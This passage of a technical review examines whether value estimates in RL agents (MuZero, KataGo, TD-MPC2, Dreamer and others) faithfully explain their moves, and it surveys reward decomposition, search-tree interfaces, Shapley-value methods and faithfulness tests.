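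### Values for actions that nobody searched

On a full-size board, Gumbel MuZero searches at most 16 of 362 actions. To train the policy network, it needs a value for the other 346 as well, so it "completes" the list by giving all of them the same number, an estimate of how good the position is under the current policy:

$$v_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{1+N}\left(\hat{v} + N\,\frac{\sum_{\text{visited}} \pi(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_{\text{visited}} \pi(a)}\right)$$

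N is the total number of visits, v̂ is the value network's estimate for the position, and π is the prior. The fraction is the average search value of the visited actions, weighted by their priors.

Suppose the search visits only actions 1 and 2 of the example, 50 times in all, and the value network estimates the position's value at 0.45. The weighted average is (0.7 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60) / 0.9, or about 0.522, and v_mix is about 0.521. Action 3 gets the v_mix value although the search never tried it. Action 3 would then rank above action 1 in a list of completed values, and a reader might wonder why the agent passed over action 3.

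The completed value is a sensible training target because it neither raises nor lowers the logit of an untried action. It does not affect the choice of move, because the agent chooses only among shortlisted actions. A variant, Full Gumbel MuZero, also uses completed values to select actions deeper in the tree. The prior and the noise keep an untried action off the shortlist. In evaluation on Go, where there is no noise, the shortlist is the 16 moves that the policy network rates highest.

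When actions are continuous, as with the force on a robot's joint, an agent can't search them all and has to use a shortlist. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) extended MuZero to such cases by sampling a small set of actions and searching only those. A list of this agent's values can be used to compare the sampled actions with one another, but it doesn't include the rest.

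### KataGo maximises something other than the win rate

KataGo is an open-source Go program that many players use to study their own games. The rules of Go are programmed into it, so its model makes no errors about what position follows a move. Players usually look at the win rate it displays for each candidate move.

KataGo's search uses a different number, called utility, which has one term for winning or losing and another for the score. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) writes that KataGo descends its tree by a formula much like MuZero's, in which the value of a move is the average predicted utility of the positions below it. Posting as lightvector in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu describes utility as what KataGo aims to maximise.

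A move with a lower win rate can have a higher utility. In an invented example, move A wins 96% of the time by a narrow margin, and move B wins 95% of the time by a large one. On a scale from −1 to 1, their win terms are 0.92 and 0.90. If their score terms are 0.01 and 0.06, their utilities are 0.93 and 0.96. KataGo would then have reason to favor B, which would look like a mistake to a player who compared only win rates.

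The move with the highest average utility doesn't always win either. KataGo has a setting, useLcbForSelection, that compares moves by a lower confidence bound, which is the average utility minus a safety margin. The margin shrinks as a move collects simulations. With this setting on, a move can displace the most visited one if its bound is higher and it already has a reasonable share of the leader's visits. Suppose three moves end the search like this:

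| Move | Visits | Average utility | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| B | 250 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| C | 40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

KataGo plays B, which has neither the most visits nor the highest average. A fair explanation would be "It played B because B was the best move it was reasonably sure of." There is only thin evidence that the setting makes KataGo stronger. In the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023), a user recalls that the setting did better in internal tests.

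KataGo reports the relevant numbers. docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, which documents a third-party interface to the program, lists separate fields for win rate, utility, a lower bound on each, the prior, the visits and a "play selection value". In *Some Qestions about KataGo and Lizzie*, lightvector explains that the familiar win-rate graph presumably plots another quantity, an average over all the moves searched, weighted by visits. This average is a value for the whole position, and it is usually a little worse for the player to move than the value of the best move.

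In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tracked win rate, utility, lower bound and visits while KataGo searched Go endgames that an exact solver had already solved. In one endgame, KataGo began to select a winning move, P9, after about 1,600 visits. With deeper search, its value estimate for P9 fell, and it switched to C5, which loses. The switch fits an explanation in terms of value, even though the estimate was wrong. But Husna and Müller did not intervene on any of the four statistics, so we can't tell which of them caused the switch.

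### Planners that score whole sequences

TD-MPC2 (Hansen et al., 2024) uses continuous actions to control simulated robots and other bodies. It has a learned world model but no search tree. To choose an action, it proposes many short action sequences, uses the model to predict the result of each, and scores each sequence.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, use a planner of this kind and set out the procedure. It samples 256 sequences of 8 actions and computes for each

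$$G = \sum_{\tau=0}^{7} d_\tau\, r(z_{\tau+1}) + d_8\, V(z_8)$$

where z is the latent state, r the predicted reward, V the critic's estimate, and d a discount that also allows for the chance that the episode ends early. The planner averages each score over 4 imagined runs, keeps the 32 best sequences, and samples new ones that resemble them. After 4 rounds it has a plan. A pure planner executes the plan's first action, throws the rest away and plans again from the next state.

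Values affect the choice because every score includes the value of the final state. In many tasks they also make up most of the score. If an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely and γ is 0.99, the whole return is 100. The first 8 steps contribute about 7.7 of that, and the terminal value contributes the rest. But the choice between two plans depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose plan A has rewards of 5 and a discounted terminal value of 80, while plan B has 7 and 79. The planner picks B because of its higher rewards, even though the terminal value makes up over 90% of both scores.

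The scores are also for sequences of actions, whereas a list of action values needs one number per action. An analyst could report the best score among the sequences that start with a given action, or their average score, but the two can rank actions differently. With continuous actions, hardly any two sequences start with exactly the same action. The most faithful report would compare whole plans and split each score into imagined rewards and terminal value. Even that report can be wrong about how well a plan would work, because search favors sequences whose value the model or the critic overestimates.

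### Language models that write down a value for each move

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues trained a language model on board games to write out candidate moves with an estimate of each move's winning chances. If a program then plays the move with the highest estimate, the estimates directly explain its choice, because lowering that estimate below another move's would change the choice. However, the estimates summarise what the model learned in training, and the list doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

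It is less clear whether the values influence the move when the model itself writes the move after the list of values. The move can depend on the values, but the model might have produced the same move with the numbers scrambled. If the model writes the move first, the values that follow can't have influenced it. Schultz and colleagues also used their model to guide a tree search, where the influence of the values on the move depends on the search's selection rule.

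### Dreamer's critic teaches the actor and then drops out

Dreamer uses its critic's estimates only in training, and it uses them in two ways. The return it computes for an imagined action includes the critic's estimates of later states. Dreamer then subtracts the critic's estimate of the state where the action began. If the critic rates a state at 6.0 and the imagined returns after actions A and B are 7.5 and 5.0, the differences are +1.5 and −1.0. Training makes A more likely in that state and B less likely, in proportion to these differences. Hafner and colleagues divide the differences by a measure of the returns' spread when that spread is large, and they add a small bonus for keeping the policy random.

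An analyst can still compute a value for each action of a finished agent, as described earlier, but that number isn't quite the training signal either. The critic changed throughout training, and its final version supplied the signal only at the end. The actor also generalises, so its probabilities in a given position partly reflect what it learned in others. The computed values don't include the randomness bonus. They therefore approximate the signal the actor would receive if training continued, and they may not match what the actor does.

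Like Dreamer, the agent in *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) learns a model but acts directly with its policy network. It matched MuZero's results on Atari, so you can't tell from how well an agent plays whether it used any value estimates while playing.

Tran and Yu built a hybrid, which they tested on control tasks rather than games. During training, their agent imagines the return of a searched plan and the return of what the actor would do anyway, and repeats the second calculation to see how much it varies. It executes the plan's first action only if

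$$\bar{G}_{\text{plan}} - \bar{G}_{\text{actor}} > 2\,s$$

where s is the standard deviation of the actor's imagined returns. If the plan averages 12.0, the actor 10.5 and s is 1.0, the lead of 1.5 is too small, and the agent follows the actor although the plan has the higher value. In evaluation, the agent switches off the planner and uses the actor alone. The same agent in the same situation may thus act on a comparison of values during training and not afterwards.

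Those comparisons still affected what the actor learned. On three difficult manipulation tasks, it succeeded 53% of the time on average after training with the full method, and 32% after training in which the agent executed every plan. The base agent, a recent Dreamer variant, succeeded 8% of the time. None of the agents planned during evaluation, so the differences must come from training.

### Is a training signal a reason for the move?

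One can argue that the critic's estimates explain the attack. If the critic had rated the consequences of attacking lower, the actor would have learned to attack less often, so the estimates are among the causes of today's attack. We accept explanations like this for people. A chess player may play an opening move from memory, without calculating, and still be right to say that she plays it because it leads to good positions. She or someone else worked that out long ago, and her habit comes from that work.

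The argument against this explanation is that Dreamer's actor doesn't use a value estimate when it chooses an action, so changing the critic at that point wouldn't change the action. The chess player can recall her old analysis and give up the move if she finds a mistake in it, but the actor has no such access to the critic. If the critic now rates attacking below retreating, the actor may attack anyway, and it would be false to say it did so "because attacking had the highest value".

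Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. The critic helps explain why the agent has its policy, but not how the agent got from this position to this move. The two claims also need different evidence. To test influence at the moment of choice, one changes a value during play and watches the action. To test influence in training, one retrains the agent with an altered critic or reward, which takes far more compute. A list computed from the final critic can't replace that retraining. We can't say that Dreamer chose an action for its value, but we can say that training favored actions like it if someone has done the retraining.

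The same distinction applies within agents that do use value estimates during play. In MuZero and Gumbel MuZero, value estimates from the current search influence the move, and those from earlier searches also influence it through the prior.

| Design | Rule that picks the action | Role of value at the moment of choice | What a value list can claim to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Most visits, or sampling by visits | Indirect: steers the simulations | Why the search spent its simulations as it did |
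| Gumbel MuZero | Highest sum of noise, logit and scaled search value | Direct, alongside the prior | The choice among shortlisted actions, if it also shows priors and noise |
| KataGo | Visits, adjusted by a lower bound on utility | Direct and indirect, through utility | The choice, if it shows utility, bounds and visits; win rate alone is not enough |
| TD-MPC2 | First action of a high-scoring sequence | Direct: the terminal value is part of each score | The choice between plans, if it separates rewards from terminal value |
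| Language model with a move list | Highest listed value, if a program picks it | Direct | The choice, but not where the numbers came from |
| Tran and Yu's agent, in training | The plan if its lead is large enough, otherwise the actor | Direct: decides whether to override the actor | Why the plan did or did not replace the actor's action |
| Dreamer, and Tran and Yu's agent in evaluation | The actor alone | None | At most, roughly what training rewarded |

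## How are value estimates turned into explanations?

Only the differences between action values, not how high the values are, help explain why an agent preferred one action to another. This follows from a result about reward shaping, which means giving a learning agent extra rewards as guidance.

### Gaps survive a change that levels do not

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged in any environment. The designer first picks a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

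$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, an agent that goes in a circle collects bonuses that add up to zero, so it can't earn points by circling instead of playing (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

To see what the bonuses do to action values, add them up along a line of play that starts in s₀:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

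Each bonus cancels part of the one before it. If the potential is 0 once the game has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever moves the agent makes. Every action value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same.

In the two-move game from the first section, A was worth 5.4 and B 4.8, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 5 to the opening position, 10 to the position after A, and 2 to the position after B. Playing A adds a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 immediately and −10 on the next move, discounted to −9, for a total of −5. Playing B adds −3.2 immediately and −2 on the next move, discounted to −1.8, so the total is again −5. The new action values are 0.4 for A and −0.2 for B. The gap is still 0.6, but B now has a negative value although it earns 5 points in the game. The split between immediate reward and later value has also changed,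 with A's immediate reward rising from 0 to 4.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes levels look even less informative. It compares a learner that receives these bonuses with one that receives none but starts with every action value raised by the potential, Φ(s). It proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their play is indistinguishable, even though their action values differ by Φ(s) in every state.

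The size of a gap still depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also preserves the optimal policy, as Ng and colleagues note, but it turns a gap of 0.6 into a gap of 6 without making the agent prefer A any more strongly. Gaps are easier to interpret in board games because the rewards are fixed, so players can read a gap as a difference in winning chances.

The theorem covers optimal policies, and a short search is not an optimal policy. The shift differs from position to position, so it can change the lowest and highest values in MuZero's tree. MuZero uses those two numbers to rescale its values, so the same gap in points at the root may then steer the simulations differently.

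### Splitting the value by type of reward

A gap between value estimates doesn't show what the agent expects to gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing agent that swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and we can't tell which from a single number.

Their remedy is to split the reward into types c that people understand, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. The agent learns a separate action value Q_c for each type, and the parts add up to the ordinary action value. To explain why the agent prefers action 1 to action 2, one subtracts the parts:

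$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a reward difference explanation. In an invented strategy game, it might look like this:

| Reward type | Attack | Retreat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Territory | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Time | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Damage | −8 | −1 | −7 |
| Ammunition | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | +3 |

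With many reward types the list gets long, so the paper also defines a minimal sufficient explanation. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 8. Treasure alone gives only 6, but treasure and territory together give 10. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. Without territory, the smaller of the two, the advantage would be 6, and damage alone exceeds that. The short explanation is "It attacks because treasure and territory outweigh the damage", which leaves out time and ammunition.

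The parts of a value estimate are meaningful only if they are all based on the same later play. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent were going to pursue that type of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The parts showed why this happened. The gold part was calculated as if the agent would go for the gold afterwards, and the treasure part as if it would take the treasure. Going up would take the treasure and end the episode, so the agent valued walking into the wall more highly because that seemed to leave both rewards available. Their own method, drQ, trains every part as if the agent will next take the action with the highest sum of parts. They prove that its parts converge to the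 correct values when the agent stores them in a table.

Cliffworld is small enough for exact calculation, so the learned parts of the value estimate can be compared with the true ones for the agent's current policy. The average error fell to nearly zero for the neural-network version of drQ but stayed large for HRA. This comparison tests whether the estimates are accurate, which is a separate question from whether an explanation is faithful. The HRA agent walked into the wall because of the gold it expected, so an explanation that cites the gold is faithful even though the agent was never going to get it.

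Juozapaitis and colleagues' second environment, Lunar Lander, rewards a safe landing and penalizes fuel use and crashes. It also gives shaping rewards, such as for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. They were surprised to find that the shaping rewards dominated the explanations almost everywhere, even just above the pad, where the danger of crashing should matter most. If these shaping rewards had the form that Ng and colleagues describe and the estimates were exact, each shaping part would be the same for every action, so the difference between actions would be zero. At least one of those conditions therefore did not hold. Looking at the parts separately also exposed a training fault in the HRA agent, which had large positive values for some types of reward that could only be penalties. Nobody could have noticed this from the sum.

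These agents do not plan. When they are not exploring, they take the action with the highest sum, so the differences are parts of the quantity that decides the move. MuZero could split its rewards and value estimates in the same way and average each type separately during backup. The parts would then add up exactly to the search value and explain a gap between search values, but MuZero would still choose its move from visit counts, which also depend on the prior.

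The evidence that the method is useful consists of case studies in which the researchers inspected their own agents. They mention a separate study with non-experts but report no results from it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six later works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

### Building the value from readable predictions

Reward decomposition is of little use in a game whose only reward is for winning. In 2021, Lin, Lam and Fern proposed embedded self-predictions for agents in such games. A person first chooses features of the game that matter, such as damage to the enemy base. For each action, a network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. A second network computes the action's value from these predictions alone. The agent takes the action with the highest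 value, so its choice depends only on predictions that people can read and later compare with what happened in the game.

The second network may do more than add up the predictions, which makes it harder to divide a gap in value among them. In an invented example, the value of an action is the number of surviving units times the strength of each. Action B predicts 1 unit of strength 2, worth 2, and action A predicts 3 units of strength 4, worth 12. If we change the number of units first, that accounts for 4 of the 10 points between them. If we change the strength first, the number of units accounts for 8. Lin and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients, which changes all the predictions together in tiny steps and adds up the effect of each prediction. In this example, it would give 6 points to the number of units and 4 to their strength. The division of the agent's 10-point gap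 therefore depends partly on the method.

The evidence was again a set of case studies, so it doesn't show whether ordinary players would understand the agent better.

### Showing people the search tree

An agent that plans has intermediate steps that a person can inspect. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, built an interface for inspecting these steps in an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player game they made with the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base in each. Before each 30-second wave, a player buys buildings in one lane, and the buildings produce units that march and fight by themselves. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

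The agent plans with a learned world model that, unlike MuZero's, predicts states in terms people can read: the health of each base, the buildings, and how many units of each type stand in each part of a lane. The agent looks two waves ahead. It considers 20 of its own actions and 10 enemy actions for the first wave, then 5 and 3 for the second, so each of the 20 candidate actions leads to 150 possible end states. A learned value function estimates the probability of winning from each end state. The agent then computes minimax values, assuming the enemy always picks the reply that is worst for the agent, and plays the candidate with the highest value.

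Value estimates influence the move more here than in MuZero, because the same learned action values score the end states and pick the 20 candidates, without a separately trained policy prior. Minimax also makes the explanation shorter, because a candidate's value is the estimate for just one of its 150 end states. The interface starts by showing the line of play that leads to that state. MuZero's search values are averages, so no single line of play accounts for any of them.

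Three developers of the system and two designers of the agent spent about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games that the agent had lost. They soon gave up on early decisions, where nearly all actions had the same estimated chance of winning. They concentrated on decisions just before the estimate suddenly dropped and on decisions where it varied a lot between actions.

Several predicted states broke the rules of the game. In one, a badly damaged base regained health, which can't happen in Tug of War. Another contained two units of a type that the enemy had no building to produce. In a third, the researchers compared two lines of play in which both players bought only in the top lane. The bottom lane should have been the same in both, but the model predicted different numbers of units there. Lam and colleagues suggest more training on such situations, since the successful agent had rarely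 seen its own bases close to destruction late in training.

The study measured whether people who knew the agent very well could find errors in its world model. They could, but there was no comparison group, and we can't infer that players would manage it. The tree is a faithful record in the sense that the agent computed its move from it. Whether a particular error affected the move is another matter. Most of the 150 end states below a candidate could be slightly wrong without changing its minimax value at all. To find out, one would correct the predicted state, recompute the tree and see whether a different action comes out on top. (Lam and colleagues turned the inspection into a checklist in 2022, which belongs with the tests of faithfulness.)

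### Picturing the situation in which the agent would have acted differently

People often ask why an agent didn't do what they expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) answer by generating an image of the situation in which the agent supposedly would have done it. They added a second world model to DreamerV3 that runs backwards, predicting the earlier state from the later state and the action that led to it. They trained this model on the agent's stored experience with time reversed and the rewards removed.

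If a user wanted the agent to pick up an object but the agent walked past it, the reverse model starts from the state that picking it up would have produced and generates an image of the state before that. The user compares this image with the real situation. If an object appears in the image but not in the real situation, its absence may be why the agent walked past.

They tested this with 70 participants recruited online, using a two-dimensional game where an agent follows odd recipes for coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something the agent depended on, for instance by moving or removing an object. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right 1 time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw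 a generated image next to each snapshot.

| Change to the environment | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four together | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others. These results are good evidence that the images helped people find the cause of a failure.

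The generated image is much weaker evidence about why the agent acted as it did. Generating it uses neither the critic's value estimates nor the actor's probabilities, and the actor alone picks Dreamer's moves. The reverse model learned which states came before an action in the agent's experience. This connects it somewhat to the policy, because the stored actions were the agent's own, but they include exploratory actions and actions from earlier stages of training. Singh and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to put the agent into the generated state and see whether it takes the action the user wanted.

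Their setup also made the task easier than it might be elsewhere. They deliberately overfitted each agent to one fixed environment so that it would fail when something changed. They trained the reverse model in the same environment, so its images would tend to show objects in their usual places. A plain picture of the original layout might have helped participants just as much. The control group had no such picture, so the study can't show whether the model's images helped more than one would have.

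### Putting search statistics into words

Search statistics are hard to read, and two recent systems turn them into sentences. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a language model, Llama 3.3. The system stores the whole search tree with its visit counts and value estimates. When a user asks a question, the language model identifies which state and action the question is about. The system then checks whether the tree has enough data to answer, runs extra simulations from that point if it doesn't, and passes the statistics to the language model, which writes the answer.

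The extra simulations are useful if someone wants to know what would have happened after another move. But they ran after the agent had moved, so they can't have influenced its choice. If the tree held only two simulations of a move when the agent decided and the program adds 500 more, an answer based on all 502 describes the game more accurately but is a less accurate account of how the agent decided.

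Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. They wrote 21 questions by hand. The language model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases and the action in 15. Their faithfulness check tested whether an answer mentioned the right things, such as the chosen action and the risk, and 15 of the 21 answers passed all parts of it. An answer can pass this check and still give a false reason for choosing the action.

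Lu and colleagues print a sample answer explaining why the agent went left. It says that left had the highest average value, −0.733, against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down, which is consistent with the listed numbers. It then says that the agent rejected down because of its high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later it lists the risk as 78.4% for down and 58.4% for left. If 34.1% were correct, down would have been safer than left. The answer also leaves out one of the four directions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this omission and call their results preliminary. They ran no user study, so we don't know whether readers would notice such errors.

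In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) generate explanations from fixed sentence templates. The explanations are repetitive and full of percentages, but they distinguish between a move's estimated winning chances and the statistic used to select it. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, their program chose a move with estimated winning chances of 54.04%. Its explanation adds that another move had an estimate 0.02 percentage points higher but fewer visits.

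A position from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, is more extreme. The program played a move with estimated winning chances of 54.91%, although 95 other moves had higher estimates and the highest was 100%. A player who saw only these estimates would conclude that the program had blundered. According to the generated explanation, the program chose the move because of its AMAF score, which counts the result of every simulation in which the move appeared, not only those that began with it. With 4,671 simulations and 221 legal moves, the 100% estimate was probably based on very few simulations, so ignoring it was sensible.

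Kowalski and colleagues present a proof of concept with no user study, and they didn't test whether changing the AMAF scores would change the move. Even so, an explanation that cites the statistic the agent uses to select moves seems a better starting point than a fluent one that assumes the agent chose the move with the highest value. The two approaches could be combined, and Kowalski and colleagues have begun to try using a language model to polish the templates' wording.

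### Explaining the move, the result and the estimate

All the methods so far start from an action or a comparison of actions. Another family starts from the features of the situation and measures how much each one contributed. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that a feature can contribute to three things: the agent's behaviour, the return it actually gets, and the return someone would estimate.

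They divide the credit with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. If the features are revealed one at a time, each changes the result by some amount when it is revealed. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. The credit for the surviving units and their strength likewise depended on which of the two changed first, and averaging over both orders would also give 6 and 4.

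Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. Each turn costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. When a feature is unknown, Beechey and colleagues average over the situations that the vehicle could be in, given what is known. For the first junction, this gives:

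| Quantity at the first junction | Nothing known | Direction or distance known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Performance: return that the vehicle gets | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Value estimation: return that one would predict | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign helps determine which way the vehicle turns, but it doesn't affect the return, because both roads from this junction are equally long. It lowers the value estimate because it reveals that the vehicle is at the junction farther from the goal. Several earlier studies computed Shapley values for a value function, but Beechey and colleagues warn against reading the results as explanations of behaviour.

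Only the behaviour row concerns the choice, and even that row doesn't show how the agent made it. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle whose policy doesn't rely on the distances, yet distance gets half the credit for the turn because, on this route, knowing the distance is enough to work out the direction. They discuss an alternative that fills in unknown features independently of the known ones and gives no credit to a feature that the policy ignores. However, this method requires evaluating the policy in impossible situations, such as a sign that points right and reads 2 miles. For faithfulness, the alternative seems preferable whenever the policy gives sensible answers in such cases.

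The work is theoretical, with worked examples and no user study. The computation needed for an exact calculation also grows quickly, since the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The largest example, Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, has 65,536 combinations for each position.

A tic-tac-toe position shows most clearly why an explanation of a value may fail to explain a move. The agent has to block its opponent's winning line. Both players play perfectly, so every game is a draw and every position the agent reaches has the same value. Because the value never varies, the value explanation gives no credit to any square. The performance explanation correctly highlights the opponent's marks. The agent's action values would also have been informative, because blocking leads to a draw and any other move to a loss, but an explanation of the position's value alone leaves out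 this difference.

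## How can one test whether a value-based explanation is faithful?

To test the claim that an agent chose a move because of its high value, a researcher can check records of the agent's play, change the game position and watch how the agent responds, or change the value inside the agent. Records give the weakest evidence, and changing the value gives the strongest because it directly alters the supposed cause.

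*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness in driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness by checking that what the model writes and does is consistent from step to step. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the written steps help produce the action, so if a researcher replaces the written decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right.

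A mechanistically faithful model will also write consistent reasoning, but a model can write consistent reasoning without using it to compute its action. Foutter and colleagues trained a model for consistency, and on ordinary roads in Germany its overall consistency was 61.4%. They then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 road scenes. The model planned a path that suited the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes and wrote reasoning that suited it in 18.2%. It did both, with reasoning that accounted for the path, in only 7.6%. The artificial images were unlike the training data, which probably lowered all three figures, but the model often planned a suitable path without writing reasoning to match.

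The terms for faithfulness are not settled. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and uses "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that the explanation's internal steps match the model's.

Foutter and colleagues' mechanistic standard is too strict for MuZero's search values. It requires the situation to affect the action only through the stated reasons, but in MuZero the situation always affects the action through the policy prior as well. A more useful test measures how much the choice changes when the values change.

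### Agreement between values and moves

The simplest test counts how often the chosen action has the highest value. Another computes the rank correlation between search values and visit counts, which is 1 if both rank the actions in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. In the three-action example from the section on MuZero, the priors are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the search values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. After 50 simulations, the visit counts have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the values and 1 with the priors. After 800 simulations, the correlation is 1 with the values and 0.5 with the priors. Three actions are too few for a reliable correlation, so a researcher would average over many positions.

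If the agent plays an action that doesn't have the highest value, then "it had the highest value" is a false explanation of that move, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Agreement between the chosen move and the value estimates is much weaker evidence, partly because the policy and value estimates are learned from the same games. The policy therefore tends to favour high-value moves even when the current search contributes nothing. For example, MuZero compares no values when it runs a single simulation per move, but a researcher who computed one-step model values afterwards would probably find that the chosen action often had the highest value.

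Visits also affect values, because extra simulations tend to raise an action's average. A high search value can therefore be partly a result of the agent's preference for that action.

Agreement is more telling at positions where the prior and the values favour different actions. (How often this happens in trained agents is a matter for the next section.)

### Changing the position

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) gave an early warning about untested explanations in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that affect a network's output. Only 3 of these claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

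Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims, using versions of Atari games in which researchers can move objects around. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and many people claim that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on where the tunnel was, so the tunnel alone couldn't explain it. This discredits the map as evidence for the claim, but the test measured only what the map highlighted, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels.

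Their second case is more damaging. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, often because the agent died early, while the highlight stayed almost the same. Someone looking only at the map couldn't have told which changes would hurt the agent. In the third case, they found no sign that enemies became more salient as they came closer, although this had looked obvious.

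Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the researcher intended. For example, moving an enemy away from the agent's base may also clear the way to treasure. If the agent then attacks instead of defending, we can't tell whether the safety of the base or the open route caused the change.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests verbal explanations by editing the game state. The benchmark uses Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. Each of the 41 test scenarios consists of an agent, a state and a question, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

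To score an explanation, a language model turns it into five predictions, each naming an edit to the state and the action that the agent should take after it. If the explanation is that the agent makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron, one edit might remove the iron, and the agent should then do something else. A program makes each edit and runs the agent on the new state. The score is the fraction of predictions that match what the agent does, so the language model doesn't judge the results.

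Kim and colleagues compared their own method, FAX, with five alternatives:

| How the explanation came about | Fraction of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model that uses the tools as it likes | 0.18 |
| Language model with a fixed sequence of planning, tool use and drafting | 0.17 |
| The same, plus a general instruction to reflect on the draft | 0.18 |
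| FAX: the same, plus tests of the draft's claims on the agent | 0.46 |

FAX breaks its draft into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state or searching for a change that would alter the agent's action, and drops or rewrites those that fail. In a separate run that started from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.40, while reflection and the unrevised draft both scored 0.18. FAX scored higher than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. All the explanations that language models wrote were highly fluent, so fluency did not indicate which ones would predict the agent's behaviour.

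These results matter for value-based explanations because every method received the relative action values of the agent's top actions. The agents did no planning and took the action with the highest value, so those values decided the move. Even so, at most a fifth of the untested explanations' predictions were correct. A list of action values shows how the agent ranked its options in one state but not which features of the state produced the ranking, so it gives little help in predicting what the agent will do when those features change.

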